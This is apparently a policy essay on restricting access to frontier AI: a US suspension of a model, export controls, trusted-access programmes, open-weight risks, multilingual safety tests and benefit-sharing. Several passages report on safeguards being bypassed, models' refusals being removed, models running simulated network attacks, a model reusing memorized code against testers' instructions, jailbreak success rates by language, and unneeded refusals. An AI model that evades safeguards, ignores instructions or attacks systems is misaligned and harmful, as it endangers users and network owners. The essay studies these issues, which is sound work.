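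The government cited national security but gave no details in its letter. Officials had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later said his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*.

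In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the procedure. It said the weakness was narrow and that other public models could do the same things without any bypass. It argued that recalling models over such findings would stop nearly all new frontier releases if the same standard applied to everyone. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

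By the time access returned, several less capable models, one of them Chinese, had found the same software flaws, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). If so, the directive did almost nothing to keep dangerous abilities from anyone. Anthropic is not a neutral judge, and the government hasn't published its own analysis. But the company also said that testers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered both the old and the new safeguards very strong.

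Officials could fairly defend a temporary halt by saying that they had to act before anyone had finished the analysis. A model that helps criminals attack hospitals could do a lot of harm in three weeks, and most users could manage without a product they had used for only three days. Anthropic's older models remained available, as did its competitors'. But the need to act quickly doesn't explain why the halt applied only to foreigners. An American criminal could exploit a weak safeguard as easily as a foreign criminal could, and Anthropic's foreign employees might have helped to fix it.

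The law officials chose to use may explain this better than the nature of the danger. Export controls let the Commerce Department act at once, but they are designed to keep technology from foreigners. According to Just Security, a legal and policy journal, the government has no general power to require permits for AI models unless it can find that power in an existing law or Congress passes a new law. Officials worried about everyone's safety might therefore have used export controls because they had no other tool.

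Others suspect that officials wanted to hurt Anthropic, which was already in dispute with the Defense Department over military uses of its models. A contributor to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubted that officials were seriously frightened by the model and thought they were acting against a company they disliked. Both theories are hard to prove while the government keeps its evidence secret.

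The lasting remedy was a new safety filter that Anthropic trained. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also refuses harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, which is a small loss of access, but it applies to programmers equally, regardless of their location or nationality.

### How other governments reacted

Foreign governments said little about the directive in public. G7 leaders met in Évian, France, five days after it was issued, with President Trump and the heads of several AI companies present. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, says that European leaders did not discuss the directive there and that the meeting produced nothing conclusive. Foreign governments had few options, since none of them could order Anthropic to restore the service.

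RUSI expects the episode to encourage countries to build their own AI. It points to new European Commission proposals on open-source tools and computing infrastructure, and to a group of companies, including BAE Systems, that plans to design a "fully sovereign" British frontier model. Such plans take longer than two weeks to prepare, so the directive can't have caused them, but it gave their supporters a much better argument. Supporters of a British model, for example, can now justify its cost by pointing to the Friday evening when the best model became unavailable.

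Poorer countries are less able to respond in this way. RUSI thinks they will turn to open-weight models, many of them Chinese, which nobody in Washington can switch off. Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If more countries follow, American restrictions will have driven customers away from American companies and done little to keep AI out of those countries.

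Business users may also have become more cautious. A manager at the software company Black Duck told ITPro that security leaders around the world were now wary of relying on models that can suddenly disappear from the market. He was giving his impression rather than survey results. Still, a hospital that builds its records system around a foreign model has good reason to keep a second supplier, though a small hospital may not be able to afford one.

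### A voluntary framework that companies may not feel free to refuse

Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier AI, directing security agencies to develop a secret test of models' cybersecurity abilities. Companies could choose to submit new models for testing. If a model scored above a certain level, the company would give the government up to 30 days' access before letting other trusted partners use it. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days.

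Companies that take part can also work with the government to choose those trusted partners. The order contains no criteria for choosing them, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. The order states that it does not create compulsory licensing. Officials reportedly finished the detailed framework in August but have not published it.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the result is licensing in practice. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), he bases this argument on how companies behaved after the June directive. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request and told the government who they were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had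 planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly.

A licence normally means that an official sets a standard, decides whether a product meets it and controls when it goes on sale. Conner sees all three powers in the government's new role. No law forced OpenAI to wait, but the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with very different politics, also describes the order as involuntary preapproval in practice.

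The order gives companies other reasons to take part. Bharath Reddy, an Indian policy analyst, explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that early access is valuable, so companies will want a say in who gets it. The test for whether a model is covered is secret, so a company has to approach the government to find out. He acknowledges that companies could ignore the framework, but thinks this is unlikely after the events of June.

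"Licensing in practice" reasonably describes what happened to GPT-5.6, though one case doesn't establish a settled system. Under a formal licensing system, a rejected company would get written reasons and a right to appeal in court. Companies currently get neither, so it is hard to check whether officials are judging a model's danger or rewarding friendly companies.

Foreign users had no part in these decisions, although most people outside OpenAI's chosen group, including Americans, also had to wait for access. Pre-release testing of a model's ability to break into computers is a safety measure that benefits everyone who uses those computers. The US gains an advantage over other countries when its agencies see a model first and help decide who gets access next.

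Conner also asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments. This matters to the international network of safety institutes, whose members can test a model before release only if its developer lets them. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. ITPro later reported that Anthropic had withheld a newer model, Mythos 5.1, from the institute, the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. That doesn't prove the framework was responsible, but other governments can't rule it out while the text is secret.

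The European Union also claims a right to examine powerful models. RUSI points out that the EU's AI Act, a published law, sets out the Commission's powers to request documents and evaluate models. A company in India or Brazil can read that law and plan for it, but it can't plan for a secret American threshold that may determine when its most important supplier releases a product.

### Project Glasswing and trusted access

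Companies restricted their own models long before the government did. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because it feared that people would use the model for disinformation. Trusted-access programmes are more restrictive than staged release, because people outside them may wait indefinitely for access.

The best-known example is Anthropic's Project Glasswing. In April 2026 an early version of the company's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic first gave the model to about 50 organisations, and on 2 June it announced an expansion to about 200. OpenAI has a similar programme, called Daybreak, for its cybersecurity models, according to the Dutch technology site Techzine.

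Anthropic says that Glasswing has American and international partners. In June it named only Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all American, and gave no breakdown by country. RUSI saw the June expansion as an attempt to make amends with European organisations. Even so, 200 organisations cannot include more than a handful in most regions, and many countries must have none.

Supporters of such programmes argue that they also benefit non-members. When Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, it sends the repair to clinics in Nairobi as well as Seattle. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone at once, attackers could have started looking for flaws at the same time as defenders, and defenders would still have needed time to write and distribute repairs. Giving the companies that maintain widely used software a few months' head start could protect billions of people.

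This argument is good for software used worldwide but weaker for a tax system that a ministry in Ghana commissioned from a local firm, because no member of Glasswing is responsible for repairing it. It is also weaker for old computers, whose makers may no longer issue updates and whose owners may not be able to replace them. Poor countries probably have more than their share of both locally commissioned software and old computers.

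The head start is also limited. Techzine expects models as capable as Mythos to become freely available eventually, perhaps within months. By June a Chinese security company had launched a platform that, one executive told ITPro, mirrored Mythos. When attackers get such tools, the 200 members will have had time to prepare, while organisations outside may only be starting. Keeping everyone out for longer would help those organisations only if someone used the time to check their software.

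Programme managers could reduce the problem by choosing members by how many people depend on the software they maintain, regardless of country. A small team that maintains a payment system used across East Africa would then have a stronger claim to membership than a large American company whose products few people depend on. Managers could also let members scan software for hospitals and ministries that lack the staff to do it, which would protect more organisations without giving many more people access to the model.

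The US government has a narrower purpose, and the order steers help towards American infrastructure such as rural hospitals and community banks. A second piece from the Foundation for American Innovation argues that American agencies need the best models to defend American systems before adversaries, criminals and foreign governments use the same abilities against them. Any government would want to protect its own hospitals first, but this is a national security argument and makes no provision for a hospital in Peru.

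The staged return of Mythos 5 in June shows the difference. Anthropic had already accepted both American and foreign organisations into its Glasswing programme. On 26 June, some of the American ones regained access to the model. When the controls ended four days later, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for the programme's other members, including the foreign ones. The foreign members had passed the company's checks and wanted the model for the same defensive work, so some of them probably had to wait because of their nationality.

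In November Dario Amodei announced a much broader restriction, this time a voluntary one. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and has set no end date. Existing Claude models remain on sale, and the pause does not rule out early access to new models for selected organisations.

This restriction comes closest to a pure safety measure, because it excludes the public in every country and Anthropic says it will end once there are better safeguards. Commercial motives are harder to see than in the chip rules, since a company that holds back its best product gives up sales. But Anthropic alone decides when its filters are good enough, and outsiders cannot appeal. If Anthropic keeps using the new models itself, its staff will also move further ahead of everyone else. A small software firm in Nairobi will wait as long as one in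 Chicago, but the Chicago firm is more likely to have a large customer or supplier in Glasswing.

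## Does wider access make AI less safe?

Open-weight models are the best case for judging whether wider access makes AI more dangerous, because anyone with the right hardware can run them, in any country, without asking the company that made them or a government. A company that publishes a model's weights also cannot reverse that decision, whereas Anthropic can keep its newest models from the public for as long as it likes and change its mind later.

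### What a low-budget user gains

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, so a small team that downloads one starts with something it could not have afforded to build. The team can train the model further for a minority language, or for a task such as writing up medical notes. If a clinic runs the model on its own computers, patients' records stay there. The supplier also cannot change or retire a downloaded copy, a benefit that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

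Open-weight models are usually cheaper as well, partly because any cloud company can sell access to them. Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* gives an average cost per test task of $2.75 for Fable, $0.95 for Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and $0.04 for DeepSeek's best model. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested nine models on decisions about cancer treatment. The top scorer, the closed model Claude Sonnet 4.6, cost $20.68 to evaluate, while the open-weight GLM-5 scored 13% lower and cost $2.07. Both the lower cost and the worse answers would matter to a health service with many thousands of patients.

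Few people can run the best open-weight models themselves. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, lists 64 or more specialised chips for serving it. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla puts the best open model that fits on one server 10 points below the top of a general index, and the best that fits on one chip 23 points below. So a clinic with one good computer would have to send its records to an outside host to use the best open model on them. Most small users will rent from a cloud company instead, and if it raises its prices, they can move to another host and keep the same model.

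### What publishing the weights removes

The features that make wider access useful also make it less safe. If a developer cannot take a model back, clinics can keep using it, but so can criminals. Running the model on a private computer keeps medical records private, but it also hides an attack from anyone who might stop it.

Sites that host open-weight models can delete a dangerous one, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse, but determined people can find or keep copies. Flaws are also harder to fix in open-weight models than in closed ones. The developer of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version and hope people install it. Products that other companies have built on the old version also have the flaw.

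The third loss is the protection that safeguards provide. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI found it potentially harder to manipulate than other Chinese open-weight models, but said that people who host such a model themselves can get round its safeguards, however robust they are. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about the next version, GLM-5.3. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that the company's researchers weakened the model's refusals while leaving most of its normal abilities intact. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which could bias its assessment, but any laboratory can download the model and check the finding.

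Some safeguards can still work after a model is published. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times as effective at preventing later tampering as defences added after training. Removing this material may also remove knowledge that a doctor or biologist needs. The method probably works better for dangerous facts about pathogens than for hacking, because hacking relies on much the same skills as ordinary programming.

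### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and other tools. A new model that writes convincing scam emails adds very little risk if dozens of free models already do so.

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 seems to have added little risk, since anyone who wanted such a model could already download one. On a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. But the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so the existing tools were worrying in themselves.

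Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can accumulate. Suppose ten developers release models in turn, and each model raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by 0.1 percentage points. Every developer can truthfully say that its own model made little difference, but together they have added one percentage point. A fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021 in OpenAI's threshold, avoids this problem because developers cannot compare their model with last month's release instead.

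Closed models are a misleading baseline for another reason. An open-weight model that is only as capable as a closed one can still add a lot of risk, because a criminal using the closed one has to get past its safeguards without the company noticing.

The same comparison applies to benefits. When a better open-weight model comes out, a clinic that already has a good one gains only the difference between the two. The first open-weight model with a new ability is therefore likely to bring both the largest benefit and the largest risk, which makes it the hardest to decide about.

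### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models by finding when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. Raschka (2026) did this for general ability on 3 December in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. AISI and Barry did it for hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis from the research organisation Epoch AI. CAISI estimated the gap for both. Mozilla compared the length of the tasks each kind of model can complete, measured by how long they take a human.

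| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | General | Leading models | Less than a year |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | Leading models | 4.4 months |
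| Barry, 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

Open-weight models are now probably three to seven months behind closed models. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so it has narrowed, but not steadily. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that closed models pulled ahead in 2025 before a DeepSeek update narrowed the gap again. The gap also varies by country. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, about twice as far as China's Kimi.

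These figures probably make open-weight models look better than they are. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz put that model about six months behind and thought it did better on benchmarks than it would in practice. He added that models now improve more in a month than they used to. Raschka also points out that companies may reach a given score with a private model well before they sell a model that reaches it.

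### What tests of hacking ability found

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, just before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps. The strongest American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The two bodies concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be a harder target.

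GLM-5.3 came out a month later and went further. It refused none of the 13 attack scenarios, based partly on real incidents, that the security company Irregular gave it. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). AISI had cautioned in July that its figures could not predict whether open-weight models would match the latest jump in closed models' hacking ability. GLM-5.3 came close on one Anthropic test, exploiting known browser flaws almost as often as Mythos Preview, the closed model with which Project Glasswing had begun about five months earlier, in April.

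Irregular also found evidence that memorization may inflate some of these scores. In separate tests of finding flaws in open-source software, code that GLM-5.3 had memorized during training contributed to about 80% of the successful attempts examined. An attacker targeting software the model had not seen in training would get less help than such results suggest. But memorization does not explain all of the model's successes, because Anthropic's researchers also used it to find previously unknown flaws.

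Irregular's findings also matter to honest users. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when testers had told it not to. A small firm that downloads the model to manage its computers could therefore have an accident even if nobody misuses it.

This evidence covers what models can do rather than how much harm they have done. Bengio and colleagues found that systematic data on how often AI causes harm, and how severe that harm is, remain limited for most risks, so nobody can yet say how many attacks open-weight models have made possible.

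The danger is also greater for small, weakly defended networks, including those of many clinics, schools and local governments, especially in poorer countries. These institutions also have the most to gain from a free model they can adapt. Low prices help both attackers and defenders too. AISI estimated that one full attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models it compared, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

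Defenders can use open-weight models too. Hugging Face used them in July to help fight off an attempted break-in by OpenAI's models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A defender in Nairobi can download the same models without applying to a trusted-access programme.

But defenders also need time. The head start that programmes such as Project Glasswing give them ends when an open-weight model catches up, which is why AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare. Z.ai added a little to that time by holding back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and testing the model with vetted security partners, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says the episode lent credibility to both sides of the debate about publishing such models. Z.ai recognised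 the danger and acted on it voluntarily. That was more than its record suggested, since it had signed the Seoul commitments but published no safety framework by the end of 2025. However, two weeks gives a hospital very little time to update its computers.

### The danger of keeping AI in a few hands

Restricting access has dangers of its own. If three or four companies had the only models able to do a large share of research, office work and hacking, their managers, and any government able to give them orders, would have great influence over everyone who depended on the models. They could raise prices, favour allies or cut off critics. Rulers have always needed thousands of officials and soldiers, some of whom might refuse orders. In the worst case, a small group could use AI to do their work instead.

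Whether such a seizure of power could happen is hard to test, but the milder version has already happened. In June, users worldwide lost access to two models because of one government letter. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, wrote in a foreword to the International AI Safety Report 2026 that "responsible openness" of AI models was essential, along with fair access to compute and data.

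Open-weight models weaken suppliers' power over their customers. In July, DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) for one of its models, while another company charged $0.18 for the same model. Customers of a closed model can find a cheaper supplier of that model only if its developer allows it.

Open-weight models are less useful against concentrated power in general. Whoever owns the large data centres still decides who can run the biggest models, and new versions come from a small number of developers. Mozilla found that eight of the ten models used most on the marketplace OpenRouter in August had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. A country that switches to these models can keep the version it has but depends on a few Chinese companies for the next one. It also could not easily rebuild the models itself, because none of the 16 notable open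 releases Mozilla examined came with a full account of its training data.

An open-weight model that is two years behind the frontier does little to limit the power of a company with a frontier model. One that is two months behind limits it much more, but gives defenders only two months to prepare. Anyone who wants open-weight models to act as a check on powerful companies therefore has to accept some of the risk that AISI describes.

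### Who can test the models?

A second argument for openness is that more people can look for faults. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that closed models are generally unsuitable for research that evaluates models, compares them or studies how they work, because their developers reveal too little. Open weights, by contrast, let Irregular test the same files that Z.ai gave everyone else, and even a rival such as Anthropic could study them closely. If Z.ai disagrees with the findings, a third laboratory can repeat the tests.

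Bengio and colleagues note that a wider pool of researchers makes it more likely, but not certain, that someone will find a harmful flaw. Having more potential testers doesn't guarantee more tests, because running a large model takes hardware and skill that many universities lack. When researchers do find a flaw, nobody can repair the copies already in use.

Outsiders can test a model even if its weights are not published. UK AISI and CAISI tested closed American models with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary users cannot do. A developer could give universities in several countries similar access under supervision. This would provide much of the scientific benefit of open weights without helping criminals. But the developer chooses the testers and can stop inviting them, as Anthropic reportedly did when it left AISI out of testing Mythos 5.1. Supervised access would be a convincing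 substitute for open weights only if testers had a right to it.

### More developers and more racing

Spreading power among more developers can also make each of them less careful. A company can spend months on safety tests without losing its lead only if its rivals are far behind. This was the central issue in the dispute between Dario Amodei and David Sacks.

Current figures support this worry. On Raschka's measure, the best closed model is only 93 days ahead of the best open-weight one, barely longer than the 90-day wait that Amodei's plan could require. The comparison overstates the problem, because companies could continue other work during the wait and have private models in reserve. Even so, an executive who wanted to skip the wait could cite the 93-day lead as a reason.

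Politicians already use the gap this way. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that after Kimi K3 came out, Sacks argued that the United States could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation. Mowshowitz says people often exaggerate Chinese progress to argue against all AI regulation, or to persuade American companies to drop precautions on the grounds that the "genie is out of the bottle".

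Customers may add to the pressure. If a closed model refuses too many harmless requests, programmers can switch to one that refuses less, and losing them gives the company a reason to loosen its safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it used for comparison. Some of those questions may be routine for a biology student, so a stricter model isn't always better.

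The evidence that openness itself causes racing is weaker. American companies with closed models were competing fiercely before Chinese open-weight models came close, and would continue if those models disappeared. Trailing companies also depend partly on the leaders. Mowshowitz believes that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude models, a technique called distillation. If he is right, slower progress by the leading companies would also slow at least some of their followers, and a leading company would lose less by waiting than the 93-day figure implies.

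### Are models as safe in Kiswahili as in English?

Even with wide access, some people may be less protected than others, because developers do most of their safety testing in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which members of the international network of safety institutes examined this problem. Singapore led the exercise, and every other member except the United States joined. It covered Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, but did not reveal which results came from which model.

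The full English test had 699 prompts in five categories: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts in all, partly by machine, and native speakers checked them. Another AI model then judged whether each response was safe and relevant. People who knew the language did too, and their verdict decided the score.

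On average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Results were generally a little worse in other languages than in English, but within about 10 to 15%. They were also worse in Mandarin and Japanese, so the problem is not limited to languages with little text online. Both models did best at protecting intellectual property and worst at resisting trickery, where at least one model gave acceptable responses only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, both models did better in some other languages than in English.

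The choice of model could matter more than the choice of language. In Kiswahili, the two models' scores differed by as much as 31 percentage points in some categories. A Kenyan school that picked the wrong one would get much weaker protection, and might not have discovered this by testing the models in English.

The AI judge was an unreliable substitute for human reviewers. It disagreed with them on 18.9% of Japanese responses, 15% of Telugu ones and more than 5% in six of the ten languages. Most often, the model had given a warning followed by harmful information, and the judge had rated the response safe because of the warning. Automatic judging costs less than human review, but a developer that relied on it to cover dozens of languages could believe its model was safe when speakers of those languages would disagree.

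Vij and colleagues rightly treat the results as indicative. They ran most tests once, had few reviewers per language and covered only two models, neither of which was near the frontier when the results appeared in 2026. The gap between English and other languages could be larger or smaller in newer systems.

The institutes later used similar methods to test AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats in English and eight other languages. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes some changes they made after the earlier exercise, including a second AI judge and more detailed notes on response quality.

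### How better testing helps both aims

Many of the faults reviewers found made the models both less safe and less useful. The models made things up or produced gibberish more often in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili than in English. When they refused a request in Farsi, they also gave worse reasons and alternatives than in English, so a user with a legitimate need was less likely to find another way to meet it.

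Good tests can also reveal unnecessary refusals. Canada's reviewers judged Cantonese responses by Canadian law. One prompt was meant to test whether the models would infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had already expired in Canada. A refusal would have looked safe to a tester in another country, but it would have denied Canadian readers a poem they may legally copy. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture rather than translating them literally, which should catch more such mistakes.

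Testing a model's safeguards in different languages does not restrict legitimate users the way a limit on downloads does. Translators and reviewers cost money, and a developer might respond to bad results by dropping support for a language instead of fixing the safeguards. But fixing a safeguard in Kiswahili protects people well beyond East Africa, because the same model serves users everywhere.

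Countries also need a real part in designing the tests. Kenya's team reviewed the Kiswahili responses and wrote that part of the analysis. But *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) calls the arrangement "extractive collaboration" because Kenya did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the evaluation. The label is a little harsh, as the participants discussed the harm categories and refined the definitions together. Kenya could also repeat the exercise without anyone's permission if it had the hardware, because the models have open weights and Singapore published the testing tools. With a closed model, it would need the developer's cooperation.

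### From translation tools to models that can assist an attack

For a small translation tool, publishing the weights adds almost no risk of misuse, because criminals can already translate messages for free. The more serious danger is a mistranslation like the one that turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" in Tigrinya. Wider access reduces that danger because people who speak the language can test the model and correct it.

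A general chatbot no more capable than those already available for download is unlikely to increase misuse much. It is most likely to harm its own users, through bad advice or weak safeguards in their language. Better tests would help them more than a ban on publishing the weights. Bengio and colleagues likewise think that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk for models not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate.

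The case for withholding a model's weights is much stronger if the model could give serious help with an attack. Many people can still use such a model fairly safely through a service that refuses dangerous requests and monitors for misuse, but letting anyone download and adapt it permanently removes those protections. How long to wait before releasing the weights depends on the danger. A model that finds software flaws is less risky to publish after a delay of weeks or months, because software companies can fix many of the flaws in that time. A few months' delay would reduce the risk much less for a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes far longer.

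Access to building AI follows a similar pattern. A hundred more teams making small models for farmers would not pressure frontier companies to hurry, but one more frontier company might. Access to governing AI carries the least risk. Kenya's experts could have chosen the models and written the Kiswahili prompts themselves without giving anyone a more dangerous tool.

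## Can access be offered in return for safety commitments?

Poorer countries want compute, AI services and money, and a few governments and companies control most of these. Under conditional benefit-sharing, a country would receive some of them for as long as it kept to agreed safety duties. No existing access programme appears to work this way. The American rule that came closest would have offered larger chip allowances to companies with well-protected data centres, but it never took effect.

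Washington think tanks have suggested bargains over chips, but mostly for purposes other than safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) advised the Trump administration to use chips as leverage for deals with "geopolitical swing states". CNAS (2025), which specialises in security, recommended data-centre partnerships with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to stop either country from overtaking the United States in compute. That condition would not by itself stop a Gulf company from training a dangerous model.

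### Chips for Peace

The best-known plan that does require safety commitments is *Chips for Peace* (2024), by Cullen O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI. It proposes an agreement led by the United States and its democratic allies, with three commitments. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, under standards aimed only at preventing global catastrophes. Those that gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with members in the Global South. All members would use export controls and similar tools to stop non-members from undermining the first two commitments.

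The benefits would compensate countries for the cost of regulation, and the controls would make it hard to get the same chips without joining. O'Keefe thinks the founders could make this work because the United States and its allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the AI chip supply chain.

A central organisation would set the standards, and each member would write them into its own law. The organisation's experts would carry out inspections, and members would review one another, as members of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, already do. Powerful members would also contribute findings from their intelligence services. A country that broke the rules could lose its membership, and with it access to frontier chips and software.

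Recipients could choose from subsidised AI models, help with adapting them, reserved computing capacity, training or cash. O'Keefe does not specify how much donors should give or how to fund the organisation, but he warns that arms control bodies have often been short of money.

It is unclear what a country without frontier companies would promise in return for access. Malawi could ban dangerous training runs without giving anything up, because nobody there can afford one, but the ban would hardly make the world safer. Safety commitments matter more in countries with large data centres or a busy chip trade, such as the United Arab Emirates, India and Malaysia. Their governments could require companies to report large training runs, check who rents computing power and stop the resale of chips. But these countries also have money and other suppliers, so donors would have to offer them more.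 If donors offer access in proportion to the safety they get in return, the poorest countries will receive the least.

### What donors could share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) divides the ways of sharing AI's benefits into providing resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. These differ in who might pay and in how much a donor could take back, which determines how well a condition can work.

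| Benefit | Who might pay | If the recipient breaks its promises |
|---|---|---|
| **Physical chips** | Governments, philanthropists | It keeps the chips |
| **Cloud computing credits** | Governments, cloud companies | The donor can stop them |
| **Cheaper use of hosted models** | AI companies, export banks | The donor can stop it at once |
| **Model weights** | Developers | It keeps the weights |
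| **Training for engineers** | Governments, AI companies | It keeps the skills |
| **Cash** | AI companies from profits, governments from taxes | The donor can stop later payments |

Help with access to hosted models could make a difference to people who are already online. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which over a year adds up to at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries.

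Cash is the most flexible benefit because a government can spend it on whatever it lacks, such as electricity. Dennis and colleagues describe a proposal called the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise in advance to donate part of any enormous profits. Keeping such a promise once the profits exist is much harder than making it beforehand. OpenAI started with a similar idea, a cap on its investors' returns, but was reportedly planning to abandon it by the time the researchers wrote. Governments have a poor record too. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's target of spending 0.7% of national income on foreign aid.

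### The nuclear bargain

O'Keefe's title refers to "Atoms for Peace", a speech that President Eisenhower gave at the United Nations in December 1953. Eisenhower wanted to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers, and his proposal led to the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, turned the idea into an exchange. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting of their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology. The five countries it recognised as nuclear powers kept their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

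Scholars disagree about whether sharing nuclear technology helped to spread nuclear weapons. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) found that it did, and that even training scientists or supplying a research reactor made a country more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually get them. Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist. A guest post for the Council on Foreign Relations gives the example of Iran, which carried out secret plutonium experiments from 1988 to 1992 with fuel from a research reactor in Tehran that the United States had supplied in the 1960s.

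*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) is more reassuring about power reactors. It found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to start a weapons programme, or to succeed if they started one. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries had an energy programme and never pursued a bomb. Of the 17 countries that pursued a bomb from 1954 onwards, only five had begun an energy programme first, and only Argentina already had a working power reactor.

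Miller's explanation is that an energy programme makes a bomb technically easier to build but politically harder. It gives foreign intelligence agencies more purchases and buildings to watch, and it makes sanctions more painful. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. The others risked losing their fuel supply if inspectors caught them cheating. A government that wanted to hide a weapons programme was often better off without power reactors. American analysts underestimated Iraq's weapons programme in the 1980s partly because they expected it to begin with a power reactor.

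Hymans (2011) goes further, arguing with evidence from Yugoslavia that civilian cooperation can seriously hamper a developing country's ability to build weapons.

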